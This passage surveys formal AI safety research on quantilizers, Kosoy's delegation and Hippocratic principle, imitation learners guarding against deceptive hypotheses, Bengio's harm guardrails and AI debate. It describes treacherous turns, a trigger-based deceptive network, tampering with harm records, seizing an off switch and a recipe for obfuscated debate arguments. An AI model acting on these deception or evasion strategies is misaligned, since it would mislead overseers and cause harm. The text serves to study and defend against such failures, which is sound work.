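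The bound can fail if c(a) is allowed to be negative. Suppose 1% of a trader's plans do 100 units of hidden harm, another 1% do 100 units of hidden good, and the rest do neither. The trader's average harm is zero, so the bound, which is average harm divided by q, is also zero. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose only the harmful plans, giving an expected harm of 100. Real-world actions often have large side effects, both good and bad. Designers would then have to treat the good and bad effects separately, and the bound would cover only the bad ones.

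MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem because the increases in probability multiply across rounds. If a disaster requires one particular sequence of six choices, six rounds of quantilizing with q = 0.1 can make that sequence a million times as likely.

A simple variant draws a few plans from the trusted distribution and carries out the best. Suppose a scientist has a 1% chance of doing something disastrous in the next hour. An AI that has learned how she works draws five independent samples of what she might do and chooses the one it thinks will turn out best. It can choose a disaster only if at least one of the five is a disaster, and the probability of that is

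1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

Even if the AI always mistakes disaster for success, the risk of disaster stays below 5%. If one in ten of her possible hours would bring a breakthrough, the chance that the five samples include one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Whether that chance is worth the risk depends on how bad the disaster is and how well the AI can recognise a breakthrough.

### The Hippocratic principle

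In 2021 Kosoy proposed the Hippocratic principle as a rule for deciding when such trades are acceptable. It says that an AI should not make things worse, in expectation according to the user's own beliefs, than if the user carried on alone. If an AI satisfies this principle, then according to those beliefs, running it is at least as good in expectation as continuing to think about other designs.

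In symbols, let V(user) be how well things go, from the user's point of view, if she works alone, and V(AI) how well they go if the AI decides who acts. Both are averages for a given possible world. The principle requires, for every time at which someone might stop and compare them,

E[max(0, V(user) − V(AI))] ≤ ε

where the average is over the worlds the AI considers possible and ε is a small number. Gains in one world can't pay for losses in another. Suppose an AI would do 10 units of good in one world and 4 units of harm in another, and the two are equally likely. On average it does 3 units of good. The formula ignores the gain and counts the loss, giving an average shortfall of 2, so the AI breaks the rule unless ε is at least 2.

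An AI can satisfy the rule by always delegating, but then it is no help. Kosoy proposes a method for doing better, called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, in which the user reports how likely she is to succeed or fail by various dates if she keeps working alone. The AI learns to predict both her actions and her later reports. It then quantilizes over what she might do in the next short period, ranking her possible actions by how optimistic it predicts her report will be at the end of that period.

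An action may improve the user's report without improving her prospects. For example, she might eat a cannabis brownie that makes her more optimistic about her project but leaves her unable to work on it. An AI that maximized her optimism would keep giving her brownies. Kosoy counts this kind of corruption as a failure of the task, so the user's own estimate of how likely she is to fail also limits how often she would corrupt her reports.

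The short period is essential. People want help with hard tasks, so the user may well expect to fail eventually. If her chance of eventual failure is 90%, five times that is 450%, and the bound is useless. But she may also be 99% sure that she won't fail within the hour, in which case five samples keep the risk for that hour below 5%. If she reports better prospects afterwards, the improvement is probably genuine, and the AI can repeat the process. The AI should take over for an hour only when it can show that the likely gain outweighs the added risk. Otherwise small risks could accumulate, since twenty independent risks of 5% give a 64% chance of at least one failure.

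Repeated quantilizing can also go wrong if the AI has a distant goal of its own. Each hour, it could choose a human-like action that slightly advanced that goal, and after thousands of hours it might bring about an outcome that no person would have. Kosoy's method avoids this by ranking actions only by the user's report at the end of the period, so it depends heavily on those reports being well calibrated.

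Kosoy argues that an AI like this would have little reason to resist changes to its own design. It would have to resist in a way that stays close to what the user might do anyway and ends with the user reporting that things are going well, and she thinks such a strategy is unlikely to exist. This is a more direct way to get an AI to accept shutdown than breaking one of the conditions in the power-seeking theorems, but it relies on the same assumptions about the user.

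The method also limits the AI's performance. At chess, the AI would guide a player towards positions that the player recognises as good but could reach alone only by luck. It would play much better than the person, but worse than a program that simply tried to win. Kosoy concedes that it might not be competitive with an unconstrained AI, but hopes it would be good enough.

The guarantee covers only what the AI does through its intended output, such as the keys it presses on the user's keyboard. It doesn't rule out the AI exploiting a bug in its operating system and sending messages over the internet. Engineers could in principle guard against this by running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

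### The case for stating the property first

Kosoy starts with a property that would make any algorithm safe, such as low regret or the Hippocratic principle, and then looks for algorithms that provably have it. Other researchers often start with an algorithm that looks capable and then try to make it safe. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she argues that with a proof, researchers need only trust the model's assumptions to be confident that an algorithm is safe. Without one, they have to trust a series of informal steps, any of which might be wrong or rest on an unstated assumption. Experiments alone aren't enough, because without a theory it is hard to know whether their results will carry over to larger systems or new situations.

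Kosoy expects that researchers would still have to check each of the proof's assumptions against the real system, since even a provably secure protocol won't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. These checks might require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

Kosoy's successive results rely on weaker assumptions. An early version of the theory required the user to take the best action more often than any other. Delegative reinforcement learning requires only that the advisor sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap. The timeline method also allows for a user who occasionally enters a trap. Kosoy says she usually makes as many simplifying assumptions as she needs, provided that some of the core difficulty remains, and relaxes them once she has a solution.

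### Steven Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes thinks the known dangers disappear from these proofs too easily. For example, if someone asks whether an AI will seize control of its off switch, the answer in Kosoy's approach could be that it won't, because seizing the switch would earn a poor score, which would contradict the proven regret bound. The argument includes no analysis of off switches or of how the AI thinks. Byrnes couldn't point to a mistake in it, but he suspected that the hard part of the problem was hidden somewhere.

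Byrnes reasons that if a type of algorithm really has a dangerous tendency, no one can prove a good regret bound for it while ignoring that tendency. For example, an AI's concepts may change as it learns, until its goal no longer refers to what its designers meant. If only a special feature of the algorithm prevents this, any proof would have to describe that feature and explain why it works. He therefore expects proofs about highly capable AI to deal with many of the strange failures that alignment researchers worry about.

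Byrnes also doubts that an algorithm simple enough to escape these problems could be capable enough. For example, an AI that helps a researcher write about alignment can't judge whether her next idea will succeed unless it has already thought of the idea and worked out its consequences. He believes this takes more than adjusting the probabilities on a list of hypotheses. The AI has to search actively for useful concepts and learn which lines of thought lead to results, much as it would learn to win a video game. A system that pursues goals in its own thinking could come to see its off switch as an obstacle to understanding the subject.

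Kosoy replied that security proofs in cryptography don't list attacks either, and that finding such proofs takes a lot of work. She also said she does use failure stories. She asks how a proposed method would deal with each one, to check whether her model has accidentally assumed the problem away.

Kosoy agreed with Byrnes about the search for concepts and said she was trying to formalize it. She rejected his description of her work as a theory of one class of algorithms, because she is studying desirable properties that many algorithms might have. A danger inside the algorithm can still appear in her mathematics, for example as a malign hypothesis among those the AI considers. She believes that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including those based on deep networks, must have low regret relative to some natural set of starting beliefs, although nobody can yet describe those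 beliefs for deep networks.

The comparison with cryptography supports Kosoy's point that a theorem can rule out a harm without describing how it might come about. If an AI's regret is small, and seizing the off switch would make it large, then the AI almost certainly won't seize the switch. But the comparison also supports Byrnes, because an encryption proof doesn't describe how the attacker thinks, whereas a regret bound describes how well the AI itself performs. Proving such a bound for a capable AI requires understanding how it learns. Kosoy's proofs so far cover algorithms much simpler than the ones Byrnes worries about, so neither of them has been shown wrong.

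Checking against failure stories helps only with stories that someone has thought of. The SSH proof, for example, left out the length field.

### When every hypothesis is false

The theorem on delegation assumes realizability, which means that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* has the same requirement for its set of models, since planning for the worst case in the set protects the agent only if the real environment is no worse. In the real world the assumption is false because no computer can fully simulate a world that includes itself, which is also why Christiano's story about atoms failed. Two agents that try to simulate each other face a similar problem, because each simulation has to contain the other without end.

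When all of a learner's hypotheses are false, updating probabilities in the usual way may make it confident in one that predicts most things well but predicts the important ones badly. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to address this problem. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in the online mathematics reference nLab describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning for agents whose hypotheses need not include the truth.

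An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some questions open. An ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such distributions, and the agent plans for whichever one would be worst for it. Suppose the world is an endless string of zeros and ones, and a hypothesis states that every digit in an odd position is 0. The set then contains every distribution that makes the odd digits 0, whatever it implies about the even ones. To an agent with this hypothesis, a ticket that pays 1 if the seventh digit is 0 is worth 1, but the same ticket for the eighth digit is worth 0, because in the worst case that digit is 1.

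The hypothesis can be exactly true even if the even digits follow a pattern too complicated for any computer to calculate. An agent could likewise have a true hypothesis about how bottles of solvent behave without a model of the whole office, its staff and its own circuits. But an agent that plans for the worst can be so cautious that it gives up good opportunities in the parts of the world that its hypothesis doesn't specify.

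The mathematics is unfinished. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists a regret analysis for an infra-Bayesian version of bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options and its choices have no lasting effects. Extending this analysis to full reinforcement learning was still an open direction in 2023. Separately, traps make both learning and planning hard. Even with a few simple hypotheses, finding a nearly optimal plan in a world with traps is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any efficient algorithm to solve every case.

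### Computational superimitation

Kosoy aims to develop a complete alignment protocol, and delegation and quantilizing were earlier steps towards it. In 2023 her main candidate was Physicalist Superimitation, a proposed method for an AI to learn a user's values and act on them. The main candidate is now computational superimitation (COSI), which also tries to specify mathematically what an aligned AI should do.

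*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* objects that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them. It expresses the hope that Kosoy and Appel will not decide on their own that they have specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligent AI. The essay also distinguishes two meanings of "trap". An AI that disables people's means of correcting it has caused a disaster they can't reverse, but it may go on collecting plenty of reward and so not be in a trap by its own measure. A regret bound protects people only if the reward, or the human advice that stands in for it, reflects that loss.

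Kosoy answered for herself and for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), her research group. She does hope that someone will build superintelligent AI on COSI or a successor, but only when four conditions hold:

1. The theory is much more developed.
2. Researchers have tested the assumptions extensively in theory, by reducing them to a simple, intuitive core, working out what they imply, and connecting them to fields such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
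3. Researchers have tested the assumptions extensively in practice, by building small-scale models and examining them with interpretability tools that come from the same theory.
4. Waiting for stronger evidence is not feasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to agree on a pause.

The fourth condition means that CORAL would keep testing until it could wait no longer. Kosoy said the group would welcome thoughtful criticism and would publicly support a global moratorium that applied to its own work. Without a moratorium, she would not commit to waiting for an academic consensus that she believes will never come. Outsiders would then have to trust the group's judgment about its own theory and its rivals' progress. This policy is a weaker safeguard than independent review, but it is stricter than building as soon as the proof seems complete.

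The first three conditions require far more work than CORAL has had the staff to do. Kosoy applied for money to hire the group's third researcher, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, but raised nothing.

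## Deceptive hypotheses: a guarantee for learning by imitation

Kosoy's agent checks its plans against a list of hypotheses before it acts alone, so its safety depends on what the list contains. A malign hypothesis stays in use by predicting accurately, then makes a false prediction when acting on it does great harm. Nick Bostrom calls this kind of reversal in an AI the treacherous turn.

Suppose the cleaning robot learns by imitation, which means that it predicts what a human cleaner would do and does the same.

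1. The robot considers many hypotheses about the cleaner. One of them is a program that makes plans and has a goal of its own.
2. For 1,000 nights, this program correctly predicts how the cleaner leaves the front door, and the robot comes to rely on it.
3. One night there is a large amount of cash in the office. The program predicts that the cleaner would leave the door open.
4. The robot leaves the door open, and a thief takes the cash.

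A more capable imitator, standing in for an engineer, could give away control of a data center in the same way.

Past accuracy can't rule this out. A Bayesian learner multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. If a deceptive hypothesis and the true one give the same probabilities for 1,000 nights, the learner multiplies both weights by the same numbers. If the deceptive hypothesis started with four times the weight of the true one, it still has four times the weight on the night their predictions first differ.

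### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a learner that doesn't need to know which hypothesis is deceptive. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the world restarts after each attempt, as if a self-driving system got a new car after every crash. Their imitator has one continuous life and can ask the person it imitates, the demonstrator, to choose an action at any point. On each round it does the following:

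1. Rank the hypotheses about the demonstrator by weight.
2. Keep a leading set. A hypothesis belongs to it if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the leading set assigns to it.
4. Choose an action with those probabilities. They often add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.
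5. If the demonstrator chose, update the weights.

Suppose three hypotheses have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. Step 2 keeps the second, because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9, and drops the third, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. With a smaller α, the imitator keeps more hypotheses, which makes it safer but also makes it ask more questions.

Now suppose the robot has two hypotheses in its leading set, one true and one deceptive. It can either lock the door or leave it open for a colleague. Each cell lists the probability of locking the door, followed by the probability of leaving it open.

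| Night | True hypothesis | Deceptive hypothesis | Robot acts alone | Robot asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 |
| Slight disagreement | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cash in the office | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

On the night with the cash, the two hypotheses have no action in common, so the robot has to ask, even if it has not asked anything for years. The cleaner locks the door, and the weight of the deceptive hypothesis falls to zero.

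The second row shows how the safety bound works. The robot leaves the door open on its own with probability 0.1. It asks with probability 0.1, and the cleaner then leaves the door open one time in ten, which adds 0.01. The total is 0.11, compared with 0.1 for the cleaner alone. In general, if the true hypothesis is in the leading set and the robot asks with probability θ, then

P(robot's action is a) ≤ (1 + θ) × P(cleaner would do a).

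The robot's own probability of taking an action is the lowest in a set that includes the true probability, so it can't exceed the true one. Asking adds θ times the true probability. The robot is therefore at most twice as likely as the cleaner to use the solvent on any occasion. This limit fixes the weakness in Kosoy's delegation rule, which doesn't account for how rarely the advisor takes an action.

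### The bounds and their assumptions

Cohen and colleagues' theorems rest on these assumptions:

- The demonstrator's true policy is one of the hypotheses (realizability), and someone could number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
- The true policy has a starting weight w, and α is smaller than w, preferably by a few orders of magnitude.
- There are finitely many actions, and the demonstrator answers when asked.
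- For the bound on bad events, the world and the demonstrator are "fair", meaning that they respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

They need no other assumptions about the environment. The demonstrator can behave randomly and change over time.

The true policy stays in the leading set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The bound on questions concerns θ, the probability of asking on each round. With A actions,

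E[Σ θ³] ≤ s, where s = A(24/w + 12)/α³.

The sum runs over every round, so θ must shrink towards zero, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. For example, if θ were 1/√t on round t, the cubes would have a finite sum, and the robot would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million rounds.

The last bound compares bad events. Suppose an event within the first t rounds would have probability p if the demonstrator always acted. Let q be the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge while the true policy stays in the leading set. Then

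p ≥ q · exp(−(t²s/q)^(1/3)).

If p is small enough, q must be small too, and if p is zero, q is zero. Cohen and colleagues bound rare events because these may barely affect average loss. Raising the chance of an event from 1% to 2% is usually tolerable, but raising it from one in a billion to 1% may not be, because people may have kept it that rare for a good reason.

The theorem's bounds are very loose. In the door example, suppose both hypotheses start with weight ½ and α is 0.005, so that the true one drops out with probability at most 1%. One question eliminates the deceptive hypothesis, but s is 960 million, so the theorem would allow the robot to ask on each of its first 960 million nights. To guarantee that q is below 1% over 1,000 nights, p would have to be below about 10^−199,000, so this bound is informative mainly about things the demonstrator would never do.

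The algorithm does far better than this in a small test. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who picks restaurant features for three clients. The imitator considered 531,441 hypotheses about the agent's habits, and a client would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 rounds, the imitator averaged about 487 questions per run, roughly 4% of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation, and no client quit. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the theorem's value of s for this test is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. However, every hypothesis in the test assumed fixed habits, so none could make a treacherous turn.

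### How many questions a deceptive majority costs

Michael Cohen announced the result in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that the model selected by a training process pursues the goal it was trained for. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term, and others had mostly discussed the problem in words. Three months later, in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski still described most work on the subject as informal or semi-formal.

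Christiano replied with a hard case. Suppose there are a million decisions and a million hypotheses, one of them true. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action and only the true one differs. On every other decision, a single false hypothesis differs and the rest are right. The learner always sees one hypothesis disagree with the others and can't tell when it is the true one, so it has to ask about all million decisions. The number of questions can therefore grow in proportion to 1/w. For a realistic model of a person, Christiano guessed that w is below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would make the guarantee useless in practice.

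Cohen agreed about the worst case but thought it unrealistic at the start of learning. Most false hypotheses are simply wrong, and if half of them fail at each early observation, the true one gains weight exponentially fast. The important quantity later is how much weight remains on competent deceptive hypotheses compared with the true one.

Kosoy sketched an algorithm that makes this ratio explicit, for a demonstrator who doesn't act randomly and has two options. Assume that the true hypothesis has a starting weight of at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have at most ε. The learner discards everything below δ and lets the rest vote by weight:

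1. If one option leads by more than ε, or the other has no votes, choose the leading option.
2. Otherwise, ask the demonstrator and delete every hypothesis that was wrong.

Malign hypotheses can't create a lead larger than ε, so an option with such a lead must also be ahead among the harmless hypotheses. The learner asks its early questions when the vote is close, so each answer eliminates about half the remaining weight. Once that weight is near ε, only about ε/δ hypotheses can be left, and each question eliminates at least one. The learner therefore asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, or about 7 + 100 when ε is 1% and δ is 0.01%. The sketch also assumes that a vote among harmless hypotheses is safe, which Kosoy found plausible but had not proved.

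Christiano accepted this for predictable demonstrators and expected the learner to ask about (ε/δ)² questions for random ones. But he thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If a hypothesis about a person takes a trillion bits to write down, a deceptive one might easily be 100 bits shorter. Learners of this kind usually double a hypothesis's starting weight for each bit it saves, so the deceptive one would usually start with 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight.

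Cohen expected the opposite, because a deceptive hypothesis has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Removing the second part should leave a shorter, honest hypothesis. Christiano objected that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Rohin Shah gave an example of the kind that worries him. A hypothesis might simulate an alien civilization that realizes it is in a simulation, predicts well so that the learner keeps using the hypothesis, and eventually turns against the learner. The laws of the aliens' universe could be short, even though the aliens' model of the cleaner is long.

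Cohen's argument holds for a deceiver that stores an honest model as a separate part, but not for one that discovers the honest model by searching. Nobody in the discussion could show which kind has more weight. Kosoy proposed changing the starting weights so that simulated civilizations lose their advantage. Christiano feared an attacker would exploit any remaining gap between those weights and the right ones, while Kosoy thought many gaps would be useless to an attacker.

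### From ideal learners to neural networks

Hubinger first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by studying a perfect Bayesian. Shah answered that Bayesian updating plays the role of training in the theorem, and that training can still select a malign hypothesis. Hubinger withdrew the objection and became more enthusiastic about the work, but still doubted that it would carry over to neural networks. The theorem requires tracking the weights of many hypotheses, whereas gradient descent usually produces one network. Christiano added that an efficient system would probably run one hypothesis most of the time, and that running enough of them for Kosoy's vote could multiply the computation for each prediction by ε/δ, a factor that would make any such system uncompetitive at 2¹⁰⁰.

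Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking a person whenever the networks disagree. Hubinger pointed to evidence that networks trained in the same way behave alike, and increasingly so as they get larger. Vlad Mikulik similarly worried that if every network makes the same error, they will agree and the system won't ask. Cohen replied that he claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

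Kosoy also proposed training a network on artificial worlds to make predictions only when it has good reason to be confident. If engineers draw these worlds from the same distribution as the real one, the network can't tell training from use, and testing it in n worlds reduces its chance of failure to about 1/n. Hubinger thought a competitive system would have to learn from real data such as internet text, which would let it tell the two apart. For example, a deceptive network could behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for its trainers to factor, so they couldn't produce the trigger in a test.

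Realizability is easier to defend here than in Kosoy's work on traps, where an agent needs a true hypothesis about the world that contains it. An imitator needs one only about the demonstrator, and Cohen pointed out that the computer can be bigger than the person. Cohen and colleagues admit that no program will match a real demonstrator exactly, and they leave the approximate case to later research.

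### Bengio's bounds on harm

The same leading set can also be used to supervise an agent that doesn't imitate anyone. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that blocks any proposed action whose probability of harm might be too high. Its hypotheses, called theories, describe the world instead of a demonstrator. The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The average of their estimates of harm could be lower than the right member's estimate, but the highest estimate can't be.

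In practice some theories are much less credible than others, so the guardrail consults only the leading set. Suppose three theories disagree about an action:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 1% |
| Second | 0.25 | 4% |
| Third | 0.05 | 60% |

The weighted average is 4.7%. With α = 0.1, the leading set contains the first two theories and the guardrail's estimate is 4%. With α = 0.04, the set also includes the third theory and the estimate rises to 60%.

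The designers accept some chance of failure, δ. Bengio and colleagues proved that if the true theory has starting weight w and α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate in the leading set is never below the true probability of harm for any action. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a simpler rule also eventually works, in which the guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm and uses the estimate from the theory with the highest product. In the table, this again gives 60%. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations the simpler rule needs.

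They tested the guardrails on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever pays a random amount, and a payout above a certain limit makes the machine explode, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. The agent considers 1,024 theories and makes at most 25 pulls. Over 10,000 games for each setting, guardrails with α near 1 rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, they blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Guardrails with intermediate values of α did about as well as one that used the weighted average. If the theories start with equal weight, a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005, which is close to the setting that makes the agent nearly useless.

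The designers also have to choose a risk threshold. A guardrail given the exact risks still allowed many explosions when the threshold was 10% per pull, since 25 pulls at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

A more familiar problem arises when an agent can alter the record of harm. One theory may predict when harm happens, and another when the system records harm. As long as the recorder works, they make identical predictions, so no amount of data favors the first. After the recorder fails, the data favor the second, even though it is wrong about actual harm. The cloth over the cleaning robot's sensor is an earlier example of this problem. Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer. If α is small enough, both theories are likely to stay in the leading set until the recorder first fails. If the true theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first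 attempt, but this protection is lost once an attempt succeeds.

Several problems must be solved before the theorem can lead to a working guardrail. The guardrail must avoid excessive caution, estimate the weights of theories too large to write out in full, find the pessimistic theories quickly, and interpret a description of harm written in ordinary language. A neural network would have to approximate all this, and the agent might learn to propose actions that the network misjudges.

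### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out a wider research programme in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Bengio then founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it.

In July 2026, LawZero and its collaborators published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a formal safety argument about the system's central part, the Predictor. Engineers train the Predictor to approximate the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian would reach from a set of statements. Each statement carries information about its source and status, so that "someone wrote that the door was locked" doesn't become "the door was locked". The training avoids rewarding the Predictor for what happens after people read its predictions. If a false forecast could earn a better score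 by changing events, training might produce an agent that makes false forecasts on purpose. Bengio and his co-authors argue that the Predictor can predict agents and the consequences of their actions without being an agent, and that the conditions that make it accurate also penalize coordinated deception.

This addresses the origin of the treacherous turn, whereas the imitation theorem limits the damage. But the argument assumes that training closely approximates the Bayesian ideal, and Hubinger and Christiano thought the problem was in that approximation. The bandit experiment doesn't test this assumption, because with only 1,024 theories a computer can calculate every weight exactly.

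The guarantee also covers only the Predictor. Someone can still build it into an agent, and its designers intend something similar. *AI Safety* (2026) describes using the Predictor as a supervisor that forecasts the consequences of an agent's proposed actions, such as installing a software patch, alongside independent verification and operational controls. If nobody uses these forecasts to block harmful actions, even honest ones make a dangerous agent more capable.

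### The surviving stories

Several failure stories remain possible even if every proof is correct:

| Story | Why the proofs leave it open |
|---|---|
| The cleaner does something that no hypothesis allowed for, and the robot confidently copies a wrong one | The truth is not in the hypothesis class |
| Ten networks share one flaw and agree on a disastrous action | The theorem is about exact Bayesian weights |
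| A thief behaves differently when the robot is choosing | The world is not fair |
| A malign hypothesis changes the computer's hardware through the physical effects of running its program | The theorem considers only the predictions |
| Many AIs stop at once to ask for help, and the services they run collapse | Waiting for an answer does harm |
| The cleaner steals the cash, and the robot learns to do the same | The demonstrator is the standard of safety |
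| An agent uses accurate forecasts to plan a theft | The guarantee covers the Predictor alone |

Kosoy raised the story about hardware and knew of no better defense than homomorphic encryption. Christiano raised the one about many AIs stopping together.

Koen Holtman described another case in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose there are 10 billion hypotheses with equal weight, all of which have predicted perfectly so far, and α is one in 10,000. The leading set then holds only 10,000 of them, and the true one is almost certainly missing. If those 10,000 all start predicting the same harmful action at once, the imitator doesn't ask the demonstrator what to do, and it kills the demonstrator. When their predictions later differ, it does ask, but the dead demonstrator takes no action. The imitator concludes that taking no action was the demonstrator's policy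 all along, and it stops acting.

Setting α below 10⁻¹⁰ keeps every hypothesis in the set and prevents this. Under the theorem, a 1% risk of losing the true hypothesis requires α = 10⁻¹², which makes s about 5 × 10⁴⁷ with two actions.

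## Misleading arguments in AI debate: from a failed experiment to a theorem

Cohen's imitator asks a person what to do whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. This helps only if the person knows the answer, and people will want advanced AI for questions they can't answer themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI on such questions. Two AI agents receive a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents learn by playing this zero-sum game against each other. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, training should favor honest agents.

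### One game out of 10⁵⁹

Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge who works in polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size, with no limit on time.

A board game shows how debate helps. Suppose White and Black each make 20 moves, with 30 options per move, and the question is whether White can force a win. There are 30⁴⁰, or about 10⁵⁹, possible games, so nobody can check them all. In a debate, the agent that answers "yes" plays White, the agent that answers "no" plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. If White can force a win, an agent that plays White perfectly will win against any opponent, so the judge learns the answer from a single game.

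The theorem assumes perfect play, which is a strong assumption. It limits the judge's computation but not the debaters'. In the worst case, finding the right moves may take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the game, and no real AI can compute for that long. The experimental evidence was also limited. *AI safety via debate* tests the method only on images of handwritten digits, and it calls for experiments in ordinary language with human judges.

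### An honest debater who can't find the flaw

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran such tests with people as both debaters and judges, and described them in *Debate update* (2020). The debaters argued about physics problems. The first judges, hired online, often paid little attention or reasoned poorly, so the researchers added a screening test. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition kept out people who might solve the debate problems without help.

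Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response:

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Giving vague answers and steering away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
| Making true claims that together suggest something false | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
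| Using a word in one sense and later in another | The opponent can question a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later part of the debate |

People can't be copied, so in the last case a teammate who had read only the earlier part answered the questions.

One tactic survived every change of rules. Barnes and Christiano call it an obfuscated argument. Suppose the cleaning company asks an AI whether a new solvent is safe for the office wiring:

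1. The AI says that it is safe. Both debaters know that this is false.
2. The AI supports its answer with a thousand short steps, one of which is false.
3. The honest debater knows that there must be a mistake but can't find it.
4. The judge checks a few steps, finds them all true and accepts the answer. The solvent destroys the wiring.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

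- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first assertion is false. The second is then true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. If A is true, the first assertion is true and the second is false. Either way, exactly one is false, and an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater then splits both assertions in the same way. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 steps, only one of which is false.

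If one step in a thousand-step argument is false, a judge who checks a single step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the mistake. For a 95% chance, the judge must check 950 different steps. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 99.9% chance of being true, while the dishonest one claims that each is certain.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Suppose the solvent is safe and an honest debater proves it in a thousand true steps. A dishonest opponent can reply that there is a mistake somewhere but that it can't say where. The judge sees almost the same debate as before. In some honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps for the honest side to win.

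Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might require too much computation. The new finding was that people could exploit this difficulty with arguments in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics problem they had been studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The experiments therefore show that the tactic exists but not how often it would succeed.

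### Counting the honest side's effort

The experiments showed what the 2018 theorem had left out. Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that favors the correct answer whenever an AI can find it efficiently, and that requires only a manageable number of human judgements and a reasonable amount of AI computation. This turned the story into the formal problem of designing rules that let an honest debater with limited computing power still win.

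They doubted that such rules could achieve much. They argued that if the debaters work in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which contains problems where an efficient checker, possibly using random choices, can verify a complete written proof. Debate would then lose its main attraction, which was to settle a huge argument by looking at a small part of it.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) solved the problem for arguments short enough to write out. "Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater need only limited effort. They proved that the honest side can always succeed in a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

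Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out a version for arguments whose steps involve chance or uncertain human judgement. Alice defends an answer and Bob looks for mistakes:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step comes out as "yes".
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number, and the two numbers together settle the step with the probability Alice gave.
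3. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it and objects to Alice's probability.
4. If Bob objects, the judge samples that step many times. Alice wins if her probability was close to the average, and Bob wins if it wasn't.
5. If Bob never objects, the last step gives the verdict.

Obfuscation fails here because Alice must write out every step. Bob is a computer, so he can easily check all thousand steps and send the judge to the false one. The number of samples the judge needs depends on a constant K, which limits how far small errors in individual steps can shift the final answer. The number does not grow with the length of the argument, but with K = 1, the published formula still requires 20 to 30 million samples of the disputed step.

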